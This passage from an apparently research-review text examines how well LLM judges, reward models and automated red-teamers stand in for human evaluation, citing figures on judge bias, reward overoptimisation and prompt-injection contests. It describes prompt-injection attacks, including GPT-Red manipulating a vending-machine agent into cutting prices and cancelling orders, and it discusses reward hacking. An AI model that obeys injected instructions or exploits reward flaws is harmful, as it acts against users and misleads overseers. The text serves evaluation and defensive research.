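The order of the answers can change many verdicts even when the average bias is small. MiniMax M2.7 had a bias of only 0.020, but swapping the answers changed 18% of its verdicts, because shifts toward the first position and toward the second nearly cancelled out. Such errors matter little for an average over thousands of comparisons, but they make single verdicts unreliable. Order mattered more on harder questions, with the median share of changed verdicts rising from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, but for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the share on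 JudgeBench was only about 2%. Asking for a verdict in both orders and treating inconsistent verdicts as ties removes most of the problem but doubles the cost.

Length seems to affect LLM judges' verdicts less than it did in 2023. That year, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by restating the items of a list without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases and GPT-4 in 9%. Norman and colleagues found that, for every judge, the difference in length between two answers had a correlation of less than 0.011 with the verdict. A preference for a padded answer is clearly a bias, since the content is the same. But ordinary answers differ in quality as well as length, so if the longer ones were somewhat worse, a judge biased toward length could still show no correlation. Norman and colleagues' result is good evidence that judges no longer simply reward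 length, but padding could still influence them.

### Grading scales and specialist questions

Researchers who ask for scores must also choose a scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 12 graduate students and six models to score 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales, with fractions allowed. They compared the average human score with the average model score using the intraclass correlation, which, unlike Pearson's correlation, falls if one group consistently gives higher scores. The correlation was 0.85 on a scale of 0–5, 0.81 on 0–10 and 0.84 on 0–100.

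Agreement with human ratings depended more on the task and the judge than on the rating scale. On the 0–5 scale, agreement was 0.91 for rating how similar two sentences are and 0.52 for rating MT-Bench answers. Across judges, agreement on that scale ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o to 0.60 for a small Mistral model. MT-Bench was an exception to the overall result because its agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale, though each benchmark contributed only 25 items.

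MT-Bench had the lowest correlation of the six benchmarks but also the smallest average error, 8.5% of the scale. The answers probably differed little in quality, so even small errors obscured the differences. The models also agreed with one another less on MT-Bench than people did. The reliability of the averaged scores was 0.63 for the six models and 0.90 for the 12 people, equivalent to 0.22 for a single model and 0.43 for a single person.

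LLM judges do worse on specialist subjects. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of chatbot answers to 25 questions in their own field. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60% of the time, while the dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement by 4 percentage points in both fields, or one question in 25.

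Chance could account for much of the gap between GPT-4 and the experts because there were so few questions, but their written explanations suggest the gap is real. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it used a few vague symptoms to tell someone what condition they probably had. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems. It also tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one, while the experts preferred answers a client could easily follow.

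GPT-4 is long obsolete, but the weakness persists. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found more recent judges unreliable at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, though better at recognising overt harm such as violence. Different judges also often disagreed about the same output.

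### Do judges favour their own answers?

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, and that Claude-v1's was 25% higher when it judged itself. GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, and the researchers had too little data to determine whether LLM judges prefer their own answers.

Later studies used questions with known answers and measured how often a judge chose its own wrong answer over another model's right one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this confuses bias with incompetence. A judge that got a question wrong may not know which answer is right, and could choose the wrong one whoever wrote it. They therefore added a control in which a different model's wrong answer to the same question replaced the judge's own:

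self-preference = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

On a set of multiple-choice questions, Gemma-2-27B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 43%, only 1 percentage point more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers 65%, which was 23 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Over 37,448 comparisons, controlling for how judges rated other models' wrong answers accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the older method measured, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. Larger models tended to show more of the remaining bias.

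The control does not show why a judge favours its own answers. The judge may recognise its own writing, or it may find its own mistaken reasoning more convincing than another model's. The control might also understate the bias if the replacement answers come from closely related models with similar tendencies.

It is most important to distinguish a judge's bias from its general inaccuracy when the judge is used to rank models. General inaccuracy causes mistakes about every model's answers, but a judge's bias towards its own answers raises its own model's rank.

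The same ambiguity would arise if a model preferred its own output to better human work. The cause could be self-preference or an inability to recognise the better work. Replacing the model's output with another model's would help to separate the two. Either way, the model would be a poor substitute for human graders of such work.

### Judges of harm and misaligned behaviour

Alignment researchers rely on judges for important assessments. Anthropic has used its testing tool Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, an auditor model simulates users and situations, and a judge model scores the resulting transcripts for misaligned behaviour. The judge also picks out the most worrying transcripts for people to read. In a pilot, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 starting instructions that covered behaviours such as deception, sycophancy and cooperation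 with harmful requests.

#### Bloom's 40 transcripts

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a related tool that measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. The judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counts as an occurrence. The researchers labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their labels with the scores from 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human labels, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Opus's scores matched the human labels best when they were very low or very high, which suits a method that depends on a threshold.

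These figures are encouraging but imprecise. With only 40 transcripts, the uncertainty interval around the 0.86 correlation runs from about 0.75 to 0.93. The researchers also refined the judge's instructions by correcting mistakes these two models had made, which they acknowledge probably improved both models' results. They chose transcripts from across the range of scores, which tends to produce a higher correlation than a random sample of mostly harmless conversations would.

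The 40 transcripts cover 12 behaviours, and about three transcripts per behaviour is too few to tell whether the judge recognises blackmail as well as flattery. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that easy and frequent criteria can dominate a pooled figure, and recommend also calculating agreement for each criterion and averaging the results. The sample is also too small to show whether the judge makes the same errors for every model it assesses, which a fair ranking requires. Gupta and colleagues used Opus 4.1 to compare 16 models from several developers, including Anthropic.

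A second test comes closer to trial-level evidence. The researchers wrote system prompts that gave Claude models ten different quirks, such as flattery or defending inanimate objects, and hid these prompts from the judge. Bloom's scores clearly separated the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the transcripts showed was about as common in the ordinary model. The scores therefore followed real changes in behaviour, but these changes were large and deliberate, so the test leaves open whether Bloom could detect a smaller one, such as a slight increase in deception between two versions of a model.

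Gupta and colleagues also had judges score the same transcripts five times. Claude models almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's varied considerably. As with Qwen 3 8B, this consistency does not show that the Claude models' scores are right.

#### High agreement on harmfulness

Papers that use a judge to detect harmful replies often include a small human check, and agreement is usually high. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a safety judge matched the majority of three human raters on 95 of 100 final answers. A second judge, which was used to detect safety awareness in the model's reasoning, matched the majority on 93. All 100 outputs came from one model without any special attack. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), the majority vote of three judges agreed with human labels on about 94% of replies, in a sample of 100 harmful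 and 100 harmless replies for each language.

Two judges can agree on most replies and still disagree about many of the unsafe ones. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used two judges to label whether a model had complied with unsafe requests. They agreed on 95.2% of replies, but their kappa was 0.67. These figures imply that each judge flagged about 8% of replies and agreed with only about 70% of the other's flags. On 185 replies, kappa between a human annotator and one judge was 0.86, but this sample deliberately included more unsafe replies than usual, which tends to raise kappa.

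The meaning of "harmful" varies too. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) shows that some judge prompts define a reply as harmful if it contains unsafe content, while others also require it to be relevant and useful to someone with bad intentions. Unworkable instructions for making a weapon are harmful under the first definition but not the second. Two judges can therefore each agree closely with their own human raters yet report very different rates of harm for the same model.

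#### When attacks produce the outputs

Researchers often use these judges to decide whether an attack has made a model produce harmful output, but attacks can lead to strange outputs that are rare in validation sets. *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (2025) compared five judges against labels agreed by three experts on 200 replies to attacks. The best judge, GPT-4o, had a kappa of 0.73, which suggests that a good judge can still agree fairly well with experts on at least some attacks.

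*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reached a much bleaker conclusion. Its researchers attacked four models with five methods, ran a safety judge called StrongREJECT on the outputs, and collected human labels for 6,642 outputs that it had flagged as harmful. People considered only 1,437 (22%) of them harmful, even though the definition of harm included partial compliance and instructions that would fail in practice. The researchers then tested four other safety judges on the labelled outputs, and on average these did only slightly better than chance.

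Despite that result, the judges may do better than chance on attack outputs in general. The test set contained only outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged, so it left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. A judge could do badly on this set and still be right about the great majority of outputs. The selection may also explain part of the contrast with GPT-4o's kappa of 0.73. Nobody labelled the outputs that StrongREJECT classified as safe, so the study did not measure how much harm StrongREJECT missed.

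But flagged outputs are exactly what determines an attack's reported success rate. The researchers propose correcting it:

corrected success rate = reported success rate × share of flags that are correct

If only 22% of flags are correct, a reported success rate of 50% falls to 11% after correction. The share of correct flags differs between attacks, so the correction can also change which attack looks strongest.

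Attacks that make many attempts are especially likely to exploit a judge's mistakes. The Best-of-N attack in the study altered a request at random, generated up to 10,000 outputs, and kept the one that a judge considered most harmful. Suppose that the model never produces anything harmful and that the judge wrongly flags just one output in 10,000, independently each time. The probability of at least one false success per request is then

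1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

so the attack would appear to succeed on 63% of requests. A validation set of 100 or 200 outputs would almost certainly contain no such error, and the judge's false-alarm rate would look like zero. To estimate the real success rate, researchers have to label a sample of the flagged outputs from each attack and each model.

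## Does a reward model that predicts human preferences also train a better model?

A flaw in an LLM judge makes an evaluation result wrong, but the same flaw in a reward model does more damage, because training makes the model produce more of whatever the reward model overrates. Developers mostly validate reward models the way they validate judges, by measuring agreement with human choices, but this agreement only roughly predicts the results of training.

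### How a reward model learns from comparisons

In each training pair, a person has chosen one answer and rejected the other. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters so that the usual formula for preference probabilities, the *Bradley-Terry model*, makes these choices as probable as possible. This means minimising the average of

loss = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

The loss is 0.69 if both answers have the same score, 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, adding ten points to every answer to a prompt leaves it unchanged. A score of 7 is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

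A reward model can be validated against two references. The first is people's choices within held-out pairs of answers, which were not used in training. The reward model's *accuracy* is the share of these pairs in which it gives the chosen answer the higher score. The second reference is the quality of a language model trained to optimise the reward model's scores. Developers care about the second, but each measurement of it requires a training run and an evaluation, and gives one data point of trial-level evidence.

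The result also depends on how developers optimise. *Best-of-n sampling* leaves the language model unchanged, has it write n answers, and keeps the one with the highest score from the reward model. Reinforcement learning, often with an algorithm called PPO, changes the language model's parameters step by step, so its answers can drift far from those the reward model learned from. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, which a reward model can select.

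### Does accuracy predict the result?

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, built ten reward models from the same Llama model with 8 billion parameters, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Researchers cannot directly observe the exact scores behind people's preferences, so each of the ten took a turn as the "golden" standard while the other nine served as proxies. For each of the 90 combinations, the researchers measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, and how much of the possible improvement it delivered:

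share = (golden score with proxy − starting score) / (golden score with golden model − starting score)

Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with those of PPO. The paper calls this relationship weak, which seems too harsh for 0.75. But reward models with nearly the same accuracy sometimes led to quite different results. The design probably also favours accuracy as a predictor, since the ten reward models differed mainly in how noisy their labels were.

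For best-of-n, accuracy predicted the results best when the test pairs contrasted middling answers with poor ones. For PPO, pairs of excellent and middling answers worked better, probably because PPO improves the language model more and so depends more on how the reward model ranks very good answers. Calibration error, which measures how far the reward model's predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies, barely predicted the results (0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO).

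#### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had people judge language models trained with different reward models. They used each of nine public reward models to pick better and worse answers to 8,000 prompts, from 16 candidates per prompt, and trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of picks with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, then cast 12,190 votes on the nine trained models and three unmodified ones.

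The scores in the table come from the team's own summary, LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*. The second column shows each reward model's accuracy on human-labelled pairs with hard prompts. The third shows how well its ranking of 20 chatbots matched people's ranking on those prompts.

| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs | Rank correlation for chatbots | Arena score after training |
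|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 67% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 65% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 61% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| None (starting model) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork 8B | 62% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B | 57% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, produced a language model no better than the starting one. Each Arena score is uncertain by about 10 points. The best model scored 38 points above the starting model, so it would win about 55% of comparisons between the two.

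Of the 12 measures the researchers tried, accuracy on human-labelled pairs predicted the Arena scores best, and the rank correlation for chatbots barely predicted them. Their correlations with Arena score, calculated from the table, are 0.71 and −0.05. Of the nine reward models, Skywork 27B ranked the 20 chatbots best but was the least accurate on pairs, and training with it brought no improvement. A reward model can be good for evaluation but poor for training because ranking chatbots averages over many answers, so errors on individual pairs can cancel out, whereas training uses the individual preferences.

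Accuracy in a reward model's weakest prompt categories predicted the Arena scores even better than average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. LMArena suggests that a language model can exploit a weakness in any category during training. However, with only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.71 has an uncertainty range of roughly 0.1 to 0.9. The 0.80 is probably an overestimate because it was the highest of many correlations.

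#### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning on RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tested far more reward models. For most of the benchmark's nearly 1,900 prompts, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. In the test of best-of-n sampling, the language model Tülu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models chose among them. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

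The benchmark was much less informative for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used PPO with 17 different reward models to train the same language model, which initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to give poor results, but those that scored anywhere between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good language models, with averages close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO. Others did much worse despite high benchmark scores, because they were built from a different base model than the language model or trained on different prompts. The researchers therefore advise developers to follow the recipe of a top reward model with their own model and data, instead of using that reward model itself.

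Part of the difference may arise because the 113 reward models varied widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation. But Wen and colleagues also found a weaker link for PPO when they used the same ten reward models for both methods.

### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, while reinforcement learning also depends on by how much. Suppose a language model gives answer A with probability p and answer B otherwise. The gradient that pushes it toward A is

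p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B)

If p is 0.5, a score difference of 1 gives a gradient of 0.25 and a difference of 0.01 gives a gradient of 0.0025. Learning therefore starts 100 times more slowly with the second reward model, even though both rank the answers correctly. Best-of-n would choose A with either one. Developers usually rescale rewards to a common range, but this does not help if the large differences are all between answers that the language model hardly ever gives.

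*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow whenever the reward model's scores for the language model's likely answers have low variance, however accurate the reward model is. The minimum time to achieve a given improvement scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance increases the minimum time tenfold.

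They also tested this on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, treating another reward model's scores as the true reward. Compressing those scores without changing their order produced a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance. It improved the language model more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the language model's own answers correctly. After one pass through the data, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was 0.94. The negative correlation comes from only six reward models, one of them designed to be accurate and slow, so it does not mean that accuracy is harmful. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell.

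The variance also depends on the language model. A reward model may give clearly different scores to the answers one language model tends to produce, but nearly equal scores to those of another. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with the same four public reward models, the best reward model differed from one language model to the next, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every developer.

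#### Harmless and helpful errors

Some reward model errors matter more than others, and some can even help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a best answer worth 1, a mediocre answer worth 0.8 and many bad answers worth −1. If the mediocre answer is much more likely at the start, training on the true values first makes it dominant. Training then almost stalls, because the best answer has become very rare and offers little extra reward. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would lead the language model to the best answer sooner.

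The researchers also proved that errors about very unlikely answers make little difference, at least for a limited amount of training. They used these results to design a version of accuracy that ignores some harmless mistakes, and trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but every correlation was below 0.4 and some were negative. Accuracy was a better predictor in Wen and colleagues' experiment, probably because their reward models differed mainly in label noise, while these 13 were public models of many kinds. This suggests that accuracy is more useful for comparing versions of one reward model than for choosing among unrelated ones.

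#### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A reward model can also choose the right answer because of a feature that merely correlates with quality. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing. Qwen3-14B had 87.9% accuracy on RewardBench 2 and RRM-32B had 88.5%, and they were less than a point apart on two other benchmarks. When each was used to train an 8-billion-parameter language model, the reward rose steadily in both runs. The language model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, coding and other skills, but the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

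When RRM-32B chose correctly on RewardBench 2, its reasoning still didn't match a reference explanation 37% of the time, compared with 20% for Qwen3-14B. In one example, a reward model prefers a sympathetic reply to an upset user because the reply has bullet points. The choice is right, but training on it would encourage bullet points whether or not the reply was sympathetic. Two reward models are too few to prove that poor reasoning caused the collapse, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reasoning matched them. But reward models that Lai and colleagues trained to give matching reasons produced better language models than those trained only to choose correctly.

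Length can be misleading in the same way. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by making answers longer, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. The reward models' RewardBench scores correlated with training results overall, but a higher score did not always lead to a better language model.

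### Choosing the best of 100

*Goodhart's law* is the adage that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It applies even to a reward model whose errors are purely random. Suppose the true quality Q of each answer and the reward model's error E are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the proxy score is P = Q + E, the reward model ranks 75% of random pairs of answers correctly.

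Now let it choose the best of 100 answers. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. P has a variance of 2 and therefore a standard deviation of 1.41, so the winner's proxy score averages 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.55. The winner's expected true quality is

P × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)) = P/2

or about 1.77. Someone who could see quality directly would have chosen an answer worth 2.51. The reward model's choice is still far better than a random answer, which is worth 0 on average, but its score is twice its true quality. Part of the score is luck, because an answer is more likely to win if its error is large and positive. Averaged over all 100 answers, the error is about zero, so a validation set of random answers would show no bias.

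True quality keeps rising as the reward model chooses from more candidates if its errors are normally distributed, but it may not if they are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than in a normal distribution. The last row of the table uses a Cauchy distribution, a standard heavy-tailed example, scaled so that the reward model still ranks 75% of random pairs correctly.

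| Average for the chosen answer | Best of 2 | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality, chosen by true quality | 0.56 | 2.51 | 3.85 |
| Proxy score, normal errors | 0.80 | 3.55 | 5.45 |
| True quality, normal errors | 0.40 | 1.77 | 2.72 |
| True quality, heavy-tailed errors | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the winning score among 100 answers is typically around 19, and almost all of it is error. The two reward models have the same accuracy on pairs and do almost equally well at choosing between two answers, but one is about eleven times as good as the other at choosing among 100.

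### When more optimisation makes the model worse

In practice, true quality often rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps climbing, a pattern called overoptimisation. *Lecture 9* of Lambert's RLHF Book course warns that such a run looks healthy if developers watch only the reward.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure the pattern carefully. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the "gold" score that the large reward model gave its answers.

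They measured the amount of optimisation by the *KL divergence*, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers the optimised model gives. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 for the best of 100. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed two curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

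The constant α sets the initial gain, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more answers than that would lower the gold score. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

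Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also gave higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, were hardly better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard, only had the same effect as stopping training earlier.

Independent normal errors would make the gold score rise less but never make it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep favouring length after extra length stops helping. They estimate that collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model k times during a run would add β × d × log k to the final gold score, if the constants stay the same in each round.

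The study's main weakness is that its gold standard was itself a model. The curves show how one model's scores diverge from another's, and the two may share errors that people would notice. The curves also leave out any gap between the labels people give and what they really want. Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for language models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not.

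#### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same problem in methods such as DPO, which need no separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted these methods too, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. The reference was again a model's judgement, namely how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. Wen and colleagues found that how much the golden score falls as optimisation increases depends on which golden model is the reference. It barely fell with one, but with another it fell for nearly every proxy, including some of similar accuracy.

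A limit on KL divergence does not always protect against extreme errors. Suppose one answer in 100 million has a flaw that earns it at least 10,000 points, and training makes such answers appear once in 1,000. The average score rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.01, far less than the 0.19 for picking the best of two answers. The other 999 in every 1,000 answers are no better than before. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whenever errors are heavy-tailed, a language model can earn an arbitrarily high reward in this way while being no more useful than the original. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the KL penalty instead makes true quality rise without limit.

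The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, appeared to have light tails. That is mildly reassuring, but they could observe only the scores, not the errors, and they think real errors are probably not independent of quality. Light tails also don't rule out rare errors. A reward model could overrate a single answer that the original language model gives one time in a million and still have almost perfect accuracy. A language model that learned to give only that answer would have a KL divergence from the original of log(1,000,000), or 13.8. Wen and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Fluri and colleagues subtitled "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret", where regret means the loss from optimising the proxy instead of the true reward.

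The latest revision of Gao and colleagues' work concerns the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the possible improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so at best they identify the best of 2M, and the expected maximum of n normal draws grows only as the square root of log n. A thousand comparisons and a million therefore differ by a factor of √2, or 41% more improvement for a thousand times the data.

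Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, smaller proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n selection from up to 8,192 answers. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. A curve based on log M without the square root fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for its exact form. If the formula is right, developers should let the permitted KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Allowing less wastes some of the data, while allowing more risks overoptimisation. They have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or by training a language model.

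## Can automated red-teaming stand in for expert attackers?

In the other four pairs, a proxy is good if it agrees with its reference, but agreement is not the goal in red-teaming because the reference is incomplete. Developers want to know what a determined attacker could make a model do, and a team of experts can show only what it managed in the time it had. Experts and automated attackers both give a lower bound on the danger, and the automated attacker's bound may be the higher one.

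A successful attack also proves more than a failed one. If an attack makes an AI agent delete a customer's files, the agent has that weakness, whether a person or a program wrote the attack. Someone should check that the files are gone, because judges that score attacks make mistakes. If the attack fails, the developer learns only that this attack did not work on this occasion.

Comparing the success rates of automated and expert attackers doesn't show whether one can replace the other, because they may find different weaknesses. Suppose a model has 100 weaknesses, of which an automated attacker finds 80 and experts find 15. If all 15 are among the 80, the experts found nothing new. If none are, the experts found three quarters of what the automated attacker missed.

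### GPT-Red against a crowd

Earlier studies often found that people were stronger attackers than automated red-teaming systems. In July 2026, OpenAI reported the opposite for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in something a model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against its user.

The human results come from a contest reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios on a website run by the security company Gray Swan. Each scenario fixed the agent's task, the harmful action to aim for and where the attacker could insert text.

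Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an automated attacker for this kind of work. They started from GPT-5.5 and rewarded it for successful attacks, while training a group of defending models to resist them. The training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models, so GPT-Red was expensive to train, though each further attack is cheap. The team then ran it against GPT-5.1 on a replica of the contest, using scenarios that differed from those in its training. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%.

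The 13% is probably the average success rate of individual human attacks, since Wallace and colleagues describe their comparison as one of average success rates. Taken literally, it would mean that people broke GPT-5.1 in about five of the 41 scenarios, which is too few. Dziemian and colleagues' published count includes at most nine successful attacks per model in each scenario and lists 109 against GPT-5.1, so people must have broken it in at least 13 scenarios, or about a third of the total.

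A crowd is a much stronger opponent than its average member. If 13 people each had an independent 13% chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.87^13 ≈ 0.84

which happens to equal GPT-Red's rate. A real crowd would need more attempts than this because attacks on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. In Gray Swan's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one strong attack, 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Independent attempts would have brought the last two figures to 38% and 99%.

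The contest shows how much depends on what one counts. People succeeded in only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, yet they broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. (The published results leave out four pilot scenarios.)

Some of GPT-Red's attacks exposed weaknesses that are clear without a comparison to human attackers. After practising on a simulation, it attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

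### What the comparison held equal

GPT-Red and the contestants faced the same scenarios and the same target, but they worked under quite different conditions.

GPT-Red could test attacks on the target before submitting one, and its tools could show it the target's full run, the target's token probabilities and feedback from judge models. Contestants could also test attacks first, but they saw only how the agent responded. GPT-5.5, which lacked GPT-Red's special training, roughly matched people when it wrote a single attack without querying the target, and did much better when it could query the target. GPT-Red's training added a further gain. In ten other scenarios, where GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red had the same tools, they made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones.

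The contestants' effort was uneven. The 50 most active people made about 88% of the roughly 272,000 attempts. The other 414 averaged roughly 80 attempts each, spread over 13 models and dozens of scenarios. The website hid the models' names and let people switch between them at will, so a contestant stuck on one model could move to an easier one. GPT-5.1 joined only for the second of the two main waves and received fewer attempts than any other model. The prizes totaled $40,000, or $86 per contestant, which would not pay for much of a specialist's time.

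The two sides may also have been judged by different standards. In the contest, an attack usually had to cause the harmful action and leave no sign of the manipulation in the agent's final answer. For the more robust models, only 24% to 46% of the attacks that caused the action also left no sign. Wallace and colleagues do not say whether their replica required this concealment. If it did not, GPT-Red had a considerably easier task.

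GPT-Red had also trained against earlier OpenAI models, up to and including GPT-5.5, so it was attacking a familiar family of models, although the scenarios were new to it.

Most importantly, the contestants were volunteers with varying experience, so their average performance is weak evidence of what experts can do. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. Four of these families each came from a single person, and the most successful worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A developer who worries about skilled attackers should compare GPT-Red with a team of people like these four, given the same access to the target and enough time and money. OpenAI's result is strong evidence that GPT-Red beats a typical contest entry, but much weaker evidence that it would beat such a team.

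### People who automate their attacks

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compared people who automated their attacks with people who typed them by hand. Over 400 days, 1,674 users of Crucible, a website with security challenges, made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges involving language models. Users who automated at least some of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, against 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

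Users relied on at least some automation in 347 of about 6,630 user-challenge pairs, or 5.2%. The paper's abstract describes this figure as the share of users. In 187 of the 347 pairs, the user also worked by hand. The study therefore compares people working with and without a tool, whereas GPT-Red devises its attacks itself.

Users decided when to automate, but the paper's results for individual challenges suggest that they did not favor easier ones. Re-weighting the manual success rates to match the mix of challenges on which users automated gives an overall rate of about 48%, almost the same as before re-weighting.

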